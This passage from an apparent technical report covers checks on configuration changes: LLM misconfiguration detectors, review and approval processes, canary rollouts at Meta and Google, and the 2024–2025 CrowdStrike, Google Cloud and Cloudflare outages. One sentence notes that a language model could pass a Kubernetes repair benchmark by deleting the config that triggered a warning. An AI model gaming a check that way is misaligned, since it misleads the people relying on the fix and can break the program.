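| Ciri with Claude 3 Opus | 45 | not reported |

Ciri took 10 to 70 seconds per file, so it can run while the author is still editing. Of its six misses with Opus, three involved conflicts between settings and three depended on the machine the program ran on.

Every file in that comparison contained an error, though, so it doesn't show how often Ciri raises false alarms. To measure that, Lian and colleagues made a larger set with equal numbers of good and bad files. Claude 3 Sonnet had the best overall score of the eight models. It caught 85% of the bad files, and 75% of the files it flagged were bad, which means it also flagged about 28% of the good files. Most changes in a real pipeline are fine. If ten in every thousand changes were bad, Sonnet would catch eight or nine of them and flag about 280 good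 ones, and engineers would soon stop reading the warnings.

The models were good at finding values with the wrong format or outside the allowed range, with an average F1 score of about 0.8, but ordinary validators for these errors are already easy to write. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The models averaged about 0.3 on conflicts between settings and on settings that don't exist in the installed version. They were very poor at noticing when one setting has no effect because another is off, where Claude 3 Opus scored 0.04.

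They also did better on well-known settings. Lian and colleagues counted Google search results for each setting's name, and the errors the models caught tended to be in settings with more results. The shop invented `max_refund_usd`, so the model has probably never read about it. Showing the models code that uses a setting raised F1 slightly, by 0.03.

Ciri used models from 2024 or earlier, and today's much stronger models would probably catch more of the conflicts. *LLM-Based Misconfiguration Detection for AWS Serverless Computing* (2024) presents a later tool, SlsDetector, which gives the model detailed instructions on what to check, including links between settings. It doesn't use a database of examples as Ciri does, because building one takes a lot of work.

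Even so, the config file may not contain enough information to catch a mistake. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) compares a language model with rule-based checkers for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. The model found complex errors that the rules missed, but it was inconsistent on objects that hold general settings or passwords. How dangerous a mistake in those objects is often depends on how the rest of the system uses them, and a stronger model given only the same file would still lack that information.

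Fixing errors is harder than finding them. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) tested nine language models on 231 broken network configs and used formal verification (a mathematical check of the whole network's behaviour) on the repairs. The models showed promise in diagnosing the errors but couldn't reliably produce safe fixes. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) uses an easier test, counting a fix as successful if the file fits the schema and the checking tools stop raising warnings. A model could pass by deleting the part that caused the warning, even if the program needed it.

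Checks on agent configs also suffer from missing information. *$\lambda_A$* (2026) ran an automatic checker on 835 configs, and 46% of its warnings were false alarms, mostly because the config file held only part of the agent's definition and Python code held the rest. In the shop's case, a checker could approve `issue_refund: ask` without detecting that a line of Python overrides it. Simple checks that only read the files are still useful. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) used them to look for risky settings in coding agents, such as commands the agent may run without asking, and found something worth reviewing in 409 setups, or 15.4%.

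### What a reviewer sees

Facebook once left it to engineers to decide whether a config change needed review, and later made review mandatory, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management*. A reviewer can ask what no validator asks, which is whether the change is a good idea. Whether they can answer depends on what's in front of them. This is roughly what they would see if the shop raised its ceiling from $50 to $75:

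```
refund_limit.py
- MAX_REFUND_USD = 50
+ MAX_REFUND_USD = 75

support_agent.json   (generated)
- {"service": "support_agent", "max_refund_usd": 50}
+ {"service": "support_agent", "max_refund_usd": 75}

payments.json        (generated)
- {"service": "payments", "max_refund_usd": 50}
+ {"service": "payments", "max_refund_usd": 75}
```

The generated files show how far the edit spreads, but if it had reached 300 files, the reviewer would probably read the first few and skim the rest. If the tool grouped identical changes, a file that changed differently would stand out.

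But nothing here shows whether $75 is the right number. Code usually contains some of its reasoning, so a reviewer can follow the steps and find the mistake, but a config edit often contains only the result. Sun and colleagues report that about half of config changes at Facebook revise just two lines, normally the old value and the new one. The reviewer needs the author to explain the reason for the change, what harm it could do if it goes wrong, and how anyone would notice. Without that explanation, a reviewer can catch a 750 that should have been 75, but not much else.

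Programs make many changes, so reviewers have no human author to ask about them. At Facebook, automated tools made about 89% of the changes to raw configs, the files that don't come from Configerator's compiler. A person can't usefully read thousands of routine changes made by a program. It makes more sense to review the program itself, limit which fields it can change and by how much, and have validators reject anything outside those limits. The shop could let a script lower the refund ceiling during a wave of fraud but require a person to raise it again.

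### Approval from outside the team

Many companies, especially banks, require a change advisory board outside the team to approve changes. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, which draws on surveys of software teams, found no evidence that more formal outside approval is linked to fewer failed changes, but did find that heavy approval processes slow teams down. Slower teams release larger batches of changes less often, and larger batches carry more risk. DORA recommends review by colleagues on the team, with automatic tests and good monitoring.

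The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, made an earlier and harsher version of this claim, calling outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". The book's data don't quite support that. Outside approval correlated with slower delivery but not with the share of changes that fail. Companies with fragile or heavily regulated systems are also more likely to have approval boards, and a board that helped could still look useless if it started with riskier changes. These surveys cover software changes in general, so we can't tell from them whether config is different.

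At the Royal Bank of Canada, about four people review each change for around ten minutes, according to *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026). If that means ten minutes each, 100,000 changes a year would take about 67,000 hours. The person requesting a change filled in a questionnaire that determined its risk rating, and people learned which answers gave a low score. The questionnaire flagged as risky only about 20% of the changes that later caused major incidents.

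Arulpragasam and colleagues replaced it with a machine-learning model that looks at the application's importance, its links to other systems, its past incidents and the outcomes of similar changes. In a test on 203 past changes, the model flagged 22 of the 35 that had caused major incidents, or 63%. It also flagged 18 of the other 168. That looks manageable, but only because the test set contained so many bad changes. The bank had about 183 such changes in five and a half years, or 33 a year. If it makes 100,000 changes a year and the model flags the good ones at the same rate, it would flag more than 10,000 good changes to catch about 21 bad ones. (The real number may be lower, since some of the 168 had caused minor incidents and may have looked riskier than ordinary changes.)

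Amazon's Prime Video currently blocks all changes during live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model that could identify safer changes to let through. On past data, 93% of the changes it flagged were risky, and it caught 79% of the risky ones, but the team has not yet tried it during a live event. Adding the number of changed lines to the model made its predictions worse, and the shop's most expensive edit changes only one word. A company that reviews long changes carefully and approves short ones quickly may therefore be judging risk by the wrong measure.

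### When a machine writes the change

AI tools have made it much quicker to write a change, but someone still has to check it. DORA's 2025 survey found that 90% of technology professionals use AI at work. *Balancing AI tensions* (Baolin and Harvey), based on interviews with engineers at large companies, reports that the time they save on writing often goes into checking the result. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI lets teams deliver more, but often with less stability.

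Figures from 2026 are consistent with this, though they come from companies that sell tools for measuring engineering teams. DX's *AI in engineering* reports that AI now writes more than half of the code that teams merge (add to the main version of a program), and raises concerns about the size of changes and how often they fail. Lines's *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* reports that teams merge AI-assisted changes less than half as often as changes people write alone, and describes review as a bottleneck. The rate could be low because reviewers are rejecting bad work, or because they don't have time to review all the changes.

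These figures are about code, but an AI tool can propose config edits just as quickly, and each edit is small enough for a tired reviewer to approve at a glance.

Google has kept people in charge of approval even when software writes the changes in bulk. *ECO* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to write code that runs faster. The system runs every test that a change could affect, and the model reviews its own work, before the change goes to the engineers responsible for that code, who make the final decision. The paper reports that this extra work "generally fades into the background", possibly because the earlier steps filter out so much and because changes that make code faster without altering what it does are easier to check than most. By contrast, no test can determine whether a refund ceiling should be higher.

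*AURA* (2026) describes AI agents that look for problems and suggest fixes in recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. The team requires a named person to own every change that goes live. That person can reject a suggestion, and has a reason to read it properly because they must answer for it if it breaks something. Engineers came to trust the agents' findings because they could check them.

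They had good reason to check, because some severity scores were too high. The team traced the errors to the language model, which had been guessing how many user sessions each problem affected. The shop could have the same problem if an agent proposed its own refund limit and also estimated its cost. The reviewer should get that number from the payment records instead.

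## How is a configuration change tried on part of a live system, and what can that miss?

Validators, tests and reviewers check a config change before it reaches any customer. A canary then puts a few servers or users on the new value while the rest stay on the old one. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a team needs a way to deploy the change to a subset of the service and a process for judging whether the result is good. Configerator makes the partial deployment easy, and nearly all the difficulty is in judging the result.

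### From one server to a written plan

Meta's engineers used to run canaries by hand. In an example from @Scale, an engineer edits a config that a service reads on 12 servers. The engineer overrides the value on server 3 alone, lets it run for a while, and compares that server's measurements with those of the other 11. If server 3 does worse, the engineer removes the override, and only a twelfth of the service's work has suffered.

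This was slow and depended on knowledge few people had. The author had to know which services a change could break, which measurements mattered for each, and how long to wait. If the result was unclear, they had to start again with more servers.

A canary spec records those answers in advance. It is a test plan that states which machines to test on, what share of them get the new value, how long to wait, and which measurements decide whether the change passes. In the 2015 Facebook paper, which The Morning Paper quotes, the example spec has a first phase on 20 servers and a second on a full cluster of thousands. One of its rules compares click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, between servers with the new config and servers with the old one. With invented numbers, such a spec might look like this:

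```
phase 1
  new config on:  20 servers
  wait:           3 minutes
  pass if:        no more crashes than on unchanged servers

phase 2
  new config on:  one cluster of 2,000 servers
  wait:           7 minutes
  pass if:        click-through rate no more than 1% lower
                  than on unchanged servers
```

The phases differ in size because the two measurements need very different amounts of data. If the new value crashes every server that reads it, all 20 go down, and the failure is obvious without statistics. Detecting a 1% fall in clicks takes much more data. If 2% of page views normally lead to a click, the test has to distinguish 2% from 1.98%, which by a standard rule of thumb takes about eight million page views in each group. At ten views a second per server, 20 servers would need 11 hours to collect them, while a cluster of 2,000 would need less than seven minutes.

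Turning a change on for only 1% of users across the whole site may not limit a failure to those users. They are spread over all the servers, so a value that crashes a server can crash every server and cut off the other 99% too. Maurer explains this risk in *Fail at Scale*, written while he led the Facebook team responsible for the site's overall performance and reliability.

A slowdown can do the same. Maurer imagines a new feature, on for 1% of users, whose requests suddenly take a second instead of a millisecond. If a server receives 10,000 requests a second and has 100 threads, each handling one request at a time, the feature's 100 requests a second would occupy every thread, and nobody else's page would load. Facebook therefore turns the feature on first for 1% of the users who reach a small number of servers, and briefly watches those servers for crashes and other obvious trouble. Maurer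 calls this a basic "sanity check".

The current routine is longer. In Meta's *Configurations* (2026), a podcast interview, the engineers Ishwari Aghav and Joe Romano describe a canary that runs for 10 to 15 minutes on a small test group and then for 10 minutes in a whole region. Services that take longer to pick up new config get a "progressive rollout" instead, which lasts a couple of hours on average.

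### Finding the services a change can break

At first, config authors had to know which specs to run and start them by hand. Meta's config team asked each service's owners to list the configs that should trigger their spec, and built AutoCanary to use the lists. When someone edits a config, AutoCanary runs all the matching specs in parallel and blocks the change unless every one passes.

The lists were the weak point, partly because services use libraries, or shared pieces of code, that read their own configs. The owner of the shop's payment service may not know about the config that sets a timeout in a networking library, even though a bad value there could stop refunds. The lists also went out of date as services changed, and some owners had started writing their own automation to maintain them.

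So the team dropped the lists. AutoCanary now tracks which services read which configs across Meta's millions of servers, and uses those records to pick the specs. If the shop had this system, an edit to its refund ceiling would trigger the specs of both the support agent and the payment service, even if the person making the edit had forgotten that the payment service reads the number.

For several years AutoCanary was voluntary for service owners, and coverage grew slowly. When larger incidents from config changes became more frequent, the team focused on the services whose failure could do the most damage. Owners could now get a finished spec by entering a service's name, and coverage soon doubled. Other automation now looks for new services and prepares a spec for the owner to accept, and AutoCanary covers more than 80% of the services whose failure could cause a large incident.

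@Scale reports that the proportion of large incidents triggered by config changes has been falling since that push, but it gives no figures. Meta was also strengthening other safeguards at the same time, so it's hard to say how much of the fall is due to AutoCanary. A coverage figure also counts a service with a generic, generated spec the same as one whose owner has thought hard about what could go wrong.

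### Why more checks block more good changes

Canaries run on live traffic, so two trials of the same change never give quite the same measurements. Every spec will sometimes fail a change that is perfectly safe. This matters more as coverage grows, because AutoCanary needs every spec to pass. If the specs fail independently of each other, the chance that a safe change gets through is the product of their pass rates:

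```
P(safe change passes) = p1 × p2 × p3 × ... × pn
```

Here p1 is the chance that the first spec passes a safe change, p2 is the chance that the second does, and so on. If 50 specs each pass 99% of safe changes, a safe change passes all of them only 61% of the time.

@Scale describes a hypothetical safe change that triggers three specs and has an 86% chance of passing. When three more services enrol, bringing the total to six specs, the chance falls to 23%. Skipping only the fifth spec raises it to 76%.

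The fifth spec passes only about 30% of safe changes (23 divided by 76), while the other two new specs must pass about 94% each. Since one bad spec caused most of the wrong rejections, it makes more sense to find and skip such specs than to loosen all of them.

To find specs that fail because of noise, the team needed a change that was certain to be safe, so they chose an edit to a config that no program reads. Any spec that fails on this edit must be reacting to noise. A tool called Canary Spec Doctor repeatedly runs every enrolled spec on an edit like this and calculates each spec's pass rate over a recent window. AutoCanary skips the specs whose pass rate is too low and runs them again once they recover.

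Canary Spec Doctor has to test specs often because a spec can be flaky in the morning and fine by the afternoon. If it tested each spec only once a day, a flaky spec could block people's work for hours, and a healthy one could stay switched off until the next day, leaving its service unprotected.

Skipping noisy specs cut the average failure rate of individual canary runs by more than a factor of three. In the AutoCanary runs where it applies, it removes over 60% of the flakiness on average. It also removes protection, perhaps from the services that need it most, since a spec can be noisy because its service is unstable. The team has seen one large incident that a skipped spec might have caught. Skipping still seems worthwhile at a company that changes its config so often.

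Canary Spec Doctor measures only one of the two ways a spec can be wrong, though. A spec with a rule so loose that nothing ever failed it would get a perfect score.

Google made a similar compromise with a canary tool that many of its teams share. *Canary Analysis* (2018) reports that the tool's builders sometimes accepted a weaker analysis to avoid inconveniencing users, because they wanted the tool to be widely adopted. A stricter tool would have protected fewer services if teams had avoided using it. The builders also let teams start without configuring anything, in which case the tool picks default checks.

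### When engineers overrule a canary

False alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. Continuous Delivery 2.0 summarises two cases from the 2015 Facebook paper. In one, a canary halted a rollout after detecting that a new config was making logs overflow. In the other, an engineer ignored a canary's rejection of a change, which then caused crashes because of a race condition, a bug that appears only when events happen in a particular order.

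A race condition is especially easy to mistake for noise, because the same change can pass one trial and fail the next. The fault is also in the code, so an engineer who rechecked the config would have found nothing wrong with it. *Configuration Testing* (Xu and Legunsen, 2019) cites Facebook's figure that 22% of its config-related incidents came from valid changes that triggered software bugs.

More than ten years later, engineers at Meta were still dismissing failed canaries. In the podcast, Romano describes a config that crashed everything it reached. Its author saw the canary fail, assumed the failure was noise, and tried again.

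Retrying is a sensible response to a flaky check, but it weakens the check a lot. If a canary catches a certain bad change 80% of the time, the change has a 20% chance of getting through on the first attempt and a 49% chance of getting through if the engineer is willing to try three times.

The failures become much more informative when somebody looks at them together. If a spec fails one safe change in ten, two failures in a row should happen to a safe change only once in a hundred times. Meta built a layer on top of its health checks that does this. It compares the separate attempts, looks for a matching spike in each, and sends the engineer an automatic message if the pattern looks real. In Romano's example the message told the author to stop retrying, and this prevented a major outage. (The one-in-a-hundred figure assumes that the two failures are independent. If a database that the service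 relies on is struggling all afternoon, a safe change could fail twice for the same reason.)

### The Service Health Checker

A spec lists the measurements to watch, but a program has to collect them and decide whether the change can proceed. At Meta, the Service Health Checker does this, as KL and colleagues described in August 2026. It is a mandatory gate for both code and config changes. In one way this goes further than treating config like code, because both must pass the same checks.

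Each health check has a query that fetches a measurement, a threshold that turns it into a pass or a fail, and a rule about which phases of a rollout it applies to. For the shop's payment service, one might look like this:

```
query:       error rate on {hosts}
compare:     hosts with the change  vs  unchanged hosts
fail if:     more than 0.5 points higher, in over 10% of minutes
no data:     fail
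applies to:  production phases with at least 5% of hosts
```

The query is a template. The owner writes `{hosts}`, and the deployment system fills in the servers for each phase, so the same check works on a 1% canary and on a whole region. KL and colleagues consider this the most important decision in the design because it lets thousands of service owners write checks without learning how each deployment system works.

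A fixed limit, such as keeping processor use below 90%, catches gross failures, but comparing changed servers with unchanged ones is usually more useful. Suppose the shop's error rate is normally 0.5% in the morning and 1.2% in the evening rush. A fixed limit of 1% would reject every safe change in the evening, and in the morning it would accept a change that nearly doubled the errors. In a comparison, the rush raises the error rate of both groups, so the difference stays near zero if the change is safe.

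The last line is there because some checks are meaningless at some phases. If two of the shop's servers have the change and together they handle four refunds, one failed refund makes the error rate 25%.

When a phase ends, the deployment pipeline sends the Service Health Checker the list of changed servers and gets back a verdict. If the check fails, most production pipelines roll back, while some pause and call an engineer. New services start with default checks on processor use, memory, crashes and errors. Most owners never changed these defaults, so improving them did more good overall than helping individual owners write better checks. KL and colleagues say they gave the defaults too little weight for too long.

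The checks had two persistent problems, noise and drift. Some thresholds were so tight that ordinary fluctuations broke them, and other checks failed because of trouble in a service that the owner didn't run and couldn't fix. Checks also drifted out of date, so that one tuned well last year no longer suited a service that had changed every day since. Owners had no numbers to support their complaints. Romano says in the podcast that when people told him the checks were noisy and he disagreed, nobody could show who was right.

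Meta now runs a daily process that labels each verdict as a true or false alarm, using evidence such as what engineers recorded about the alert and whether someone attempted the same change again after a rollback. Owners can see which of their checks are poor. Before replacing a check, they can run the new version over 30 days of minute-by-minute records that include known incidents, and see which incidents it would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised.

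Within a year, the company-wide false positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. To check the figure, two senior engineers classified 500 randomly chosen failures by hand and found that the automatic labels understated the rate by only 0.5%. The sampling error for 500 failures is about 1.5 percentage points, far smaller than the improvement.

The manual check was important because the automatic labels can be wrong. If an engineer keeps retrying a change that really does crash servers, the process may take the retries as a sign of a false alarm and record a correct warning as false.

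KL and colleagues don't say whether the 2.7% is a share of all verdicts or only of the failures. The validation covered only failures, so it can't show how many bad changes passed. Loosening the thresholds is the easiest way to get fewer false alarms, but as KL and colleagues point out, a check that never fires catches nothing. Letting owners test a new threshold against past incidents should discourage such loosening, but the paper gives no company-wide figure for the share of bad changes that the checks catch.

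For code, *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) allows a rough estimate of how many bad releases health checks catch. It describes Meta's tool for deploying programs, which also updates servers in phases and waits for health checks between them. The paper reports that 5.4% of deployments fail, mostly in early phases with little or no effect on production, and that developers later revert or patch 0.92% of those that finish. Out of 1,000 deployments, 54 fail and about 9 of the other 946 need a later fix. If every failure were a real bug and every fix were for a bug the checks had missed, the checks would catch about 86% of bad releases. The true share could be higher or lower, since some deployments fail for other reasons and some bugs go unnoticed.

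### Fifteen bugs in 81,014 canaries

Running a canary is harder on phones than on servers. MobileConfig tests each config change in two stages. The first lasts 30 minutes and gives the change to a random 0.5% of users, with another 0.5% as a control group. The second lasts four hours and splits all users in half, one half with the change and the other without. If a key measurement gets worse in the group with the change, MobileConfig reverts the change.

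In one month MobileConfig ran 81,014 canaries and caught 15 bugs, or about one for every 5,400 canaries. According to Guo and colleagues, the first stage missed all 15 and the second stage caught them.

Part of the explanation is simple probability. If a bug affects each user with probability *p*, the chance that it affects at least one of *n* users is

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

because (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that it affects none of them. For the chance of seeing at least one case to reach 95%, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. (That is because 0.05 is roughly e⁻³.) A bug that affects one user in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 users to find.

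Suppose 10 million people open an app during the test, and a bad value crashes it for one user in 50,000. The first stage gives the value to 50,000 people. The chance that the app crashes for at least one of them is 63%, and raising that chance to 95% would take 150,000 people. The second stage gives the value to five million people, so the app will crash for about 100 of them.

But one crash isn't enough to detect a bad value, because apps also crash for other reasons. If one user in 10,000 has an ordinary crash during the test, the first stage will see about five crashes in the control group and six in the group with the bad value, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second stage, the counts would be about 500 and 600. Two groups with the same crash rate would typically differ by about 30, so a gap of 100 is hard to explain by chance. The 3/*p* rule therefore gives the smallest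 trial worth running, and the trial has to be bigger when the same symptom has other causes.

One of the real bugs fits this pattern. A developer was running an A/B test on a very small group of Android users, and a bad value in one version of the test crashed the app. The second stage recorded about 3,000 crashes. The first stage covers a hundredth as many users for an eighth of the time, so it would have recorded about four if the crashes came at a steady rate.

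Another developer turned on new code that used a little more memory. Most phones had memory to spare, and only a small fraction of the cheapest ones ran out and crashed. A larger trial helps because it includes more of these rare phones. Guo and colleagues add that only a few people may open the changed feature during a short test.

They also say that small canaries work in Meta's data centres, where they don't use trials of this size. Meta controls those servers, whereas its apps run on thousands of types of Android phone and on Android versions released over more than a decade.

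The first stage caught nothing in one month, but it is useful against rare, severe bugs, and that month may not have contained any. If a change crashed the app for everyone, the first stage would limit the damage to one user in 200, whereas without it half of all users would be affected at once. The second stage can find a bug only by exposing half of the app's users to it. Even after MobileConfig reverts the change, many phones go on using the bad value for hours unless an engineer sends an emergency push.

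Bugs this rare also make false alarms more of a problem. If 2.7% of those 81,014 canaries had wrongly rejected a safe change, there would have been almost 2,200 false alarms that month for 15 real bugs. MobileConfig's actual false alarm rate isn't public.

### What ten minutes can't show

Some faults take longer to appear than a canary runs. If a new cache setting causes a leak that would fill a server's memory in three days, the leak will use about a fifth of one percent of that memory during a ten-minute canary. KL and colleagues say that some regressions become visible only after hours of traffic. They add that a rollout can't just wait longer, because other deployments are queued behind it and the engineer is waiting for the result.

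A canary can also finish before the program has read the new value. Romano says in the podcast that some services read certain configs only when they start. During the canary, the new value sits on the server's disk, and the measurements stay healthy because the service is still using the old one. If the new value is bad, the problem appears only when the service restarts, which may be much later. He considers these configs currently the riskiest and hardest to test. Some of Meta's progressive rollouts restart the service so that it reads the new config while the checks are running.

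A canary can also miss a bad value if the program doesn't use it during the trial. Xu and Legunsen point out that it's hard to tell whether a canary exercised the changed value at all. MobileConfig does better than most here because apps report which new values they have read. But a program can read a value, such as the shop's mistyped address for a backup approver, long before using it.

A canary can expose a bad value only when the program uses it, while a software test can make the program use it. Xu and Legunsen tried the same approach as Sun and colleagues' ctests on 45 dormant configuration errors from real systems. The tests exposed all 45, although two of them needed changes by hand. A team that drops its tests because it has canaries would miss the errors that canaries are worst at finding.

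### Harm outside the test group

A comparison between two groups assumes that the change affects only one of them. Suppose the shop sets some of its web servers to fetch 100 product records at a time instead of 10. Those servers might get faster. But if the extra work overloads the database that all the web servers share, every customer's page slows down, and the difference between the two groups stays small.

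KL and colleagues say that the most harmful regressions often cross from one service to another. They use past data to identify each service's critical dependencies, and the Service Health Checker now runs the checks of those services too. This would probably catch the overloaded database, as long as the database's own checks include a fixed limit or compare it with an earlier period. A dependency added last week may not show up in past data yet.

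Overlapping trials can also make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. Aghav describes a small part of Meta's production system, with less than 1% of traffic, that several rollouts used at once. A noticeable fall in revenue there exposed a bad change, but the engineers had to go back and forth to work out whose rollout was responsible. The change would have taken down most of Meta's ad services.

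Even within one rollout, finding the change that caused a failure can take a long time, because progressive rollouts bundle at least a few hundred changes together. Engineers can test half of a failed bundle, then half of whichever half fails, and so on. A hundred changes need about seven rounds. At more than an hour a round, that fits the eight to ten hours that Aghav says the search used to take, while everyone else's changes waited. Meta now uses AI to pick the five or so most likely causes, based on the changes and the measurement that got worse, and engineers test those first. If none of them is the cause, they go back to halving.

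Romano's tools use timing in a similar way. A change that an engineer tested twice in one region should leave two spikes in that region's measurements at those times, and usually only a handful of changes fit that pattern. These spikes are useful even if the canary passed. A faulty Instagram config once reached four regions, one after another, and users were seeing errors. Because the regions had broken one at a time, the engineers could identify the change responsible and revert it within seconds. Undoing a code release would have required redeploying to all four regions.

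Bundling will get harder as AI tools write more changes. If one change in a thousand is bad, a bundle of 100 has a 10% chance of containing a bad one, and a bundle of 300 has a 26% chance. Romano says that if the number of changes triples, each one has to become correspondingly safer, or there will be many more incidents and each will take longer to diagnose.

### Harm that nobody measures

A health check can detect a problem only if it measures something the problem affects. Suppose an edit to the shop's config lets all its support staff see customers' full card numbers. A canary that checks only page speed, crashes and customer clicks would pass this edit, even if it ran on half the customers for a month, because none of those would change.

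Other harms can make the measurements look better. If the shop lets its agent issue refunds without approval, customers get their money sooner, complaints fall and conversations end faster, all of which would count as improvements over the control group. The shop could add a check on the total paid out per hour, which would catch a sudden flood of refunds but not an agent that paid the usual total to the wrong people. To find that, someone would have to read a sample of the refunds and decide which customers were owed the money.

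## What has happened when configuration took a faster path than code?

A canary protects a service only from the changes that go through it, and many config changes don't. Some companies have a routine fast path, where everyday config goes live with fewer checks than code. Some also have an emergency path that deliberately skips steps, for repairing a service that is already failing. A routine fast path carries every change, including thousands that aren't urgent, so it eventually carries a bad one. Three very large outages in 2024 and 2025 started with a bad change on a routine fast path.

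### Three routine changes

CrowdStrike sells security software whose "sensor" runs on customers' computers. CrowdStrike released new sensor code first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), none of those stages applied to Rapid Response Content, the config that tells the sensor which behaviour to look for. Each update went out to customers after a validator checked it. On 19 July 2024, one update made the sensor read a 21st input when its code supplied only 20, and Windows crashed. KL and colleagues put the number of crashed machines at 8.5 million.

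Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check requests against customers' quotas. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check to the program and released it region by region. The new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout, so the staged release never tested it. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Policies had no staged release, so this one reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed worldwide. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a customer whose checkout the outage disrupted, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

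Cloudflare, whose network carries websites' traffic and filters out attacks, releases software first to employees' traffic and then to a growing share of customers, and can revert a release automatically. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says the company had not applied this method to configuration. One configuration file listed the traits that a machine-learning model uses to recognise bots. A program regenerated the file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates. This pushed the list past the software's limit of 200 traits, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the file, as Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day.

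In all three cases the bad config set off a bug that was already in the code. CrowdStrike's bug had been on customers' machines since February 2024. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked because each had a wildcard ("match anything") in the 21st field, so the sensor never checked that field. Releasing code in stages tests it only with the config in place at the time. If the shop released new agent code in stages while `issue_refund` was set to "ask", it would learn nothing about how that code behaves once the setting is "allow".

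A short trial on a few machines would probably have stopped all three failures because they were so obvious. Google's engineers were working on theirs within two minutes, and one of Cloudflare's automated tests detected the November failure after three minutes.

Some security config loses value as it ages because attackers change their methods quickly, and this is the usual argument for the fast path. But CrowdStrike described the July update as part of regular operations, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and Cloudflare's file was one of almost 300 that its program produced every day. Cloudflare concluded in December 2025 that changing the whole network almost instantly is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

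Fast delivery also didn't give these companies a fast way back.

| Outage | Time until the company undid the change | Time until service recovered |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 1 hour 18 minutes | about 99% of sensors online by 29 July, ten days later |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | about 40 minutes | up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one of the largest regions |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | about 3 hours | 5 hours 38 minutes for all services |

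Withdrawing CrowdStrike's file did not fix the computers that had already crashed. At Google, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database, and engineers had to slow the restarts down. The usual remedy is for each program to wait a random, increasing time before retrying, which Service Control didn't do. At Cloudflare, a backlog of people trying to log in overloaded the customer dashboard soon after the main fault was fixed.

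Cloudflare also lost time on the diagnosis because its engineers first suspected an attack. The company was rolling out its database change gradually, so the query that built the file sometimes ran on an updated machine and sometimes on an old one. Every five minutes the network got either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again.

### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists several repairs. The build now fails if the number of inputs in the code doesn't match the number in the definition. The sensor checks that an input exists before reading it. CrowdStrike now tests every update, whereas it used to stress-test only the first of each type. Updates that pass a canary then move through successively wider groups of machines, with a pause at each group to collect measurements, and customers can choose when and where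 to install them. The first two repairs are specific to this kind of bug, but the staged rollout would also help against unforeseen bugs.

Google promised to release globally shared data in stages, with time to spot problems, "regardless of the business need" for speed. It also promised to put every change to a critical program behind a feature flag that is off by default. The Service Control code had been released without such a flag, which Google said would have exposed the bug in staging, its pre-production copy of the system.

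On 27 February 2026, eight months later, a config change to the safety filter shared by all of Google's Gemini models caused errors for customers for almost two hours. Google Cloud (2026) made another promise, to add "mandatory validation checkpoints" to its rollouts. This suggests that an important service could still receive a config change without a compulsory check. It doesn't prove that Google broke its earlier promises, which were about shared data and critical programs, and the incident report doesn't describe how the filter's config was rolled out.

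Cloudflare made the broadest commitment. In December 2025 it prioritised a programme called Code Orange over all other work, mainly to start releasing config the way it releases software. Each team would define in advance how to roll out its config, which measurements would show success, and what to do if the rollout failed. Cloudflare aimed to cover all production systems by the end of March 2026.

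Cloudflare's programme first caused an outage of its own. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff used to remove those addresses by hand when the customers left. Cloudflare considered manual work so close to the live system risky, so engineers automated it. The new cleanup job queried the address database for blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the filter's value empty, so the database returned every block and the job started deleting them. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer blocks went offline before an engineer stopped the job after 50 minutes, and that the incident lasted just over six hours. Only about a quarter of the blocks were affected because the job deleted them gradually. Cloudflare was building a staged rollout for this address data, but it wasn't in production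 yet.

Cloudflare declared the programme finished on 1 May 2026 (*Code Orange*, 2026). Its new system, Snapstone, bundles a config change into a package, releases it in steps, monitors the results and rolls the change back automatically if there is a problem. Teams could do this before, but they had to build most of it themselves, and many hadn't.

Cloudflare's December plan covered all production systems, but the completion post says that internal config changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases". Cloudflare first looked for high-risk types of config, and it adds others to Snapstone when reviews find them. Changes to a type that nobody has recognised as risky could presumably still reach the network instantly. The post's claim also doesn't cover changes that customers make to their own settings, which were another fast path.

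Cloudflare also changed what its programs do when they can't read their config. They now keep using the last version that worked, if there is one. If there isn't, the service either "fails open" and lets traffic through or "fails closed" and stops it, depending on what its team has chosen. Failing open is sensible when the missing config only helps to score bots, but the shop's payment service should fail closed if it can't read its refund ceiling.

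Cloudflare says the November change would now fail after reaching only a small percentage of traffic. That seems likely, since the fault was so obvious. Cloudflare also says its new coding rules would have stopped both of the 2025 outages, but this is weaker evidence because it wrote those rules after it knew what the bugs were.

### An emergency path for a billion phones

Meta built an emergency path for its phone apps after a mistake in 2016. A developer changed the maximum number of comments that one of its most popular apps would fetch from 25 to 0, and users stopped seeing comments. The team quickly corrected the value on the server. But Guo and colleagues report that most phones took more than a day to pick it up. (A validator with a minimum of 1 would have prevented all this.)

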